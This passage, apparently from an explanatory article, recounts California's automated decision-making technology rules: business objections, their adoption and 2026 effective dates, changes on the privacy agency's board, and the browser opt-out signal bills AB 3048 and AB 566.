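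The California Chamber of Commerce thought the rules still went too far. In November 2024 its representative, Ronak Daylami, had said they strayed into general AI regulation, which she said belonged to elected officials. She had asked the board to at least scale back the opt-outs for behavioural advertising and AI training, and the board removed both. Her broader objection would also apply to an opt-out limited to hiring or housing, but Proposition 24 requires the agency to write rules on opting out of ADMT. Urban pointed this out in April, when Worthe and Mactaggart discussed dropping the subject, and warned that doing so would create its own legal risk.

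### Since adoption

The Office of Administrative Law, which reviews California's regulations, approved the rules in September 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026. The rules gave businesses already using ADMT for significant decisions until 1 January 2027 to comply. Businesses had until the end of 2027 to write risk assessments for ongoing activities they had begun before 2026.

By September 2025, Worthe, Mactaggart's closest ally in the April debate, was leaving the board and Jill Hamer had joined it, according to that month's transcript (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2025). Mactaggart was still a member in November.

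He has been much less sympathetic to business on browser opt-out signals, which tell every site a person visits not to sell or share her information. Newsom vetoed AB 3048, a 2024 bill that would have required browsers to offer such a signal. At the November 2024 meeting, Mactaggart called the campaign against the bill "nothing short of appalling", compared companies that mine personal information to tobacco companies, and said he hoped the legislature would pass the bill again.

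Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal introduced a similar bill, AB 566, in 2025. The agency sponsored it, and Kemp told the board in May that new ways of tracking people by their devices had made the bill more urgent (California Privacy Protection Agency, *Reporter's Transcript of Proceedings*, 2025). Newsom signed the bill that October, and it requires browsers to offer the signal from January 2027.
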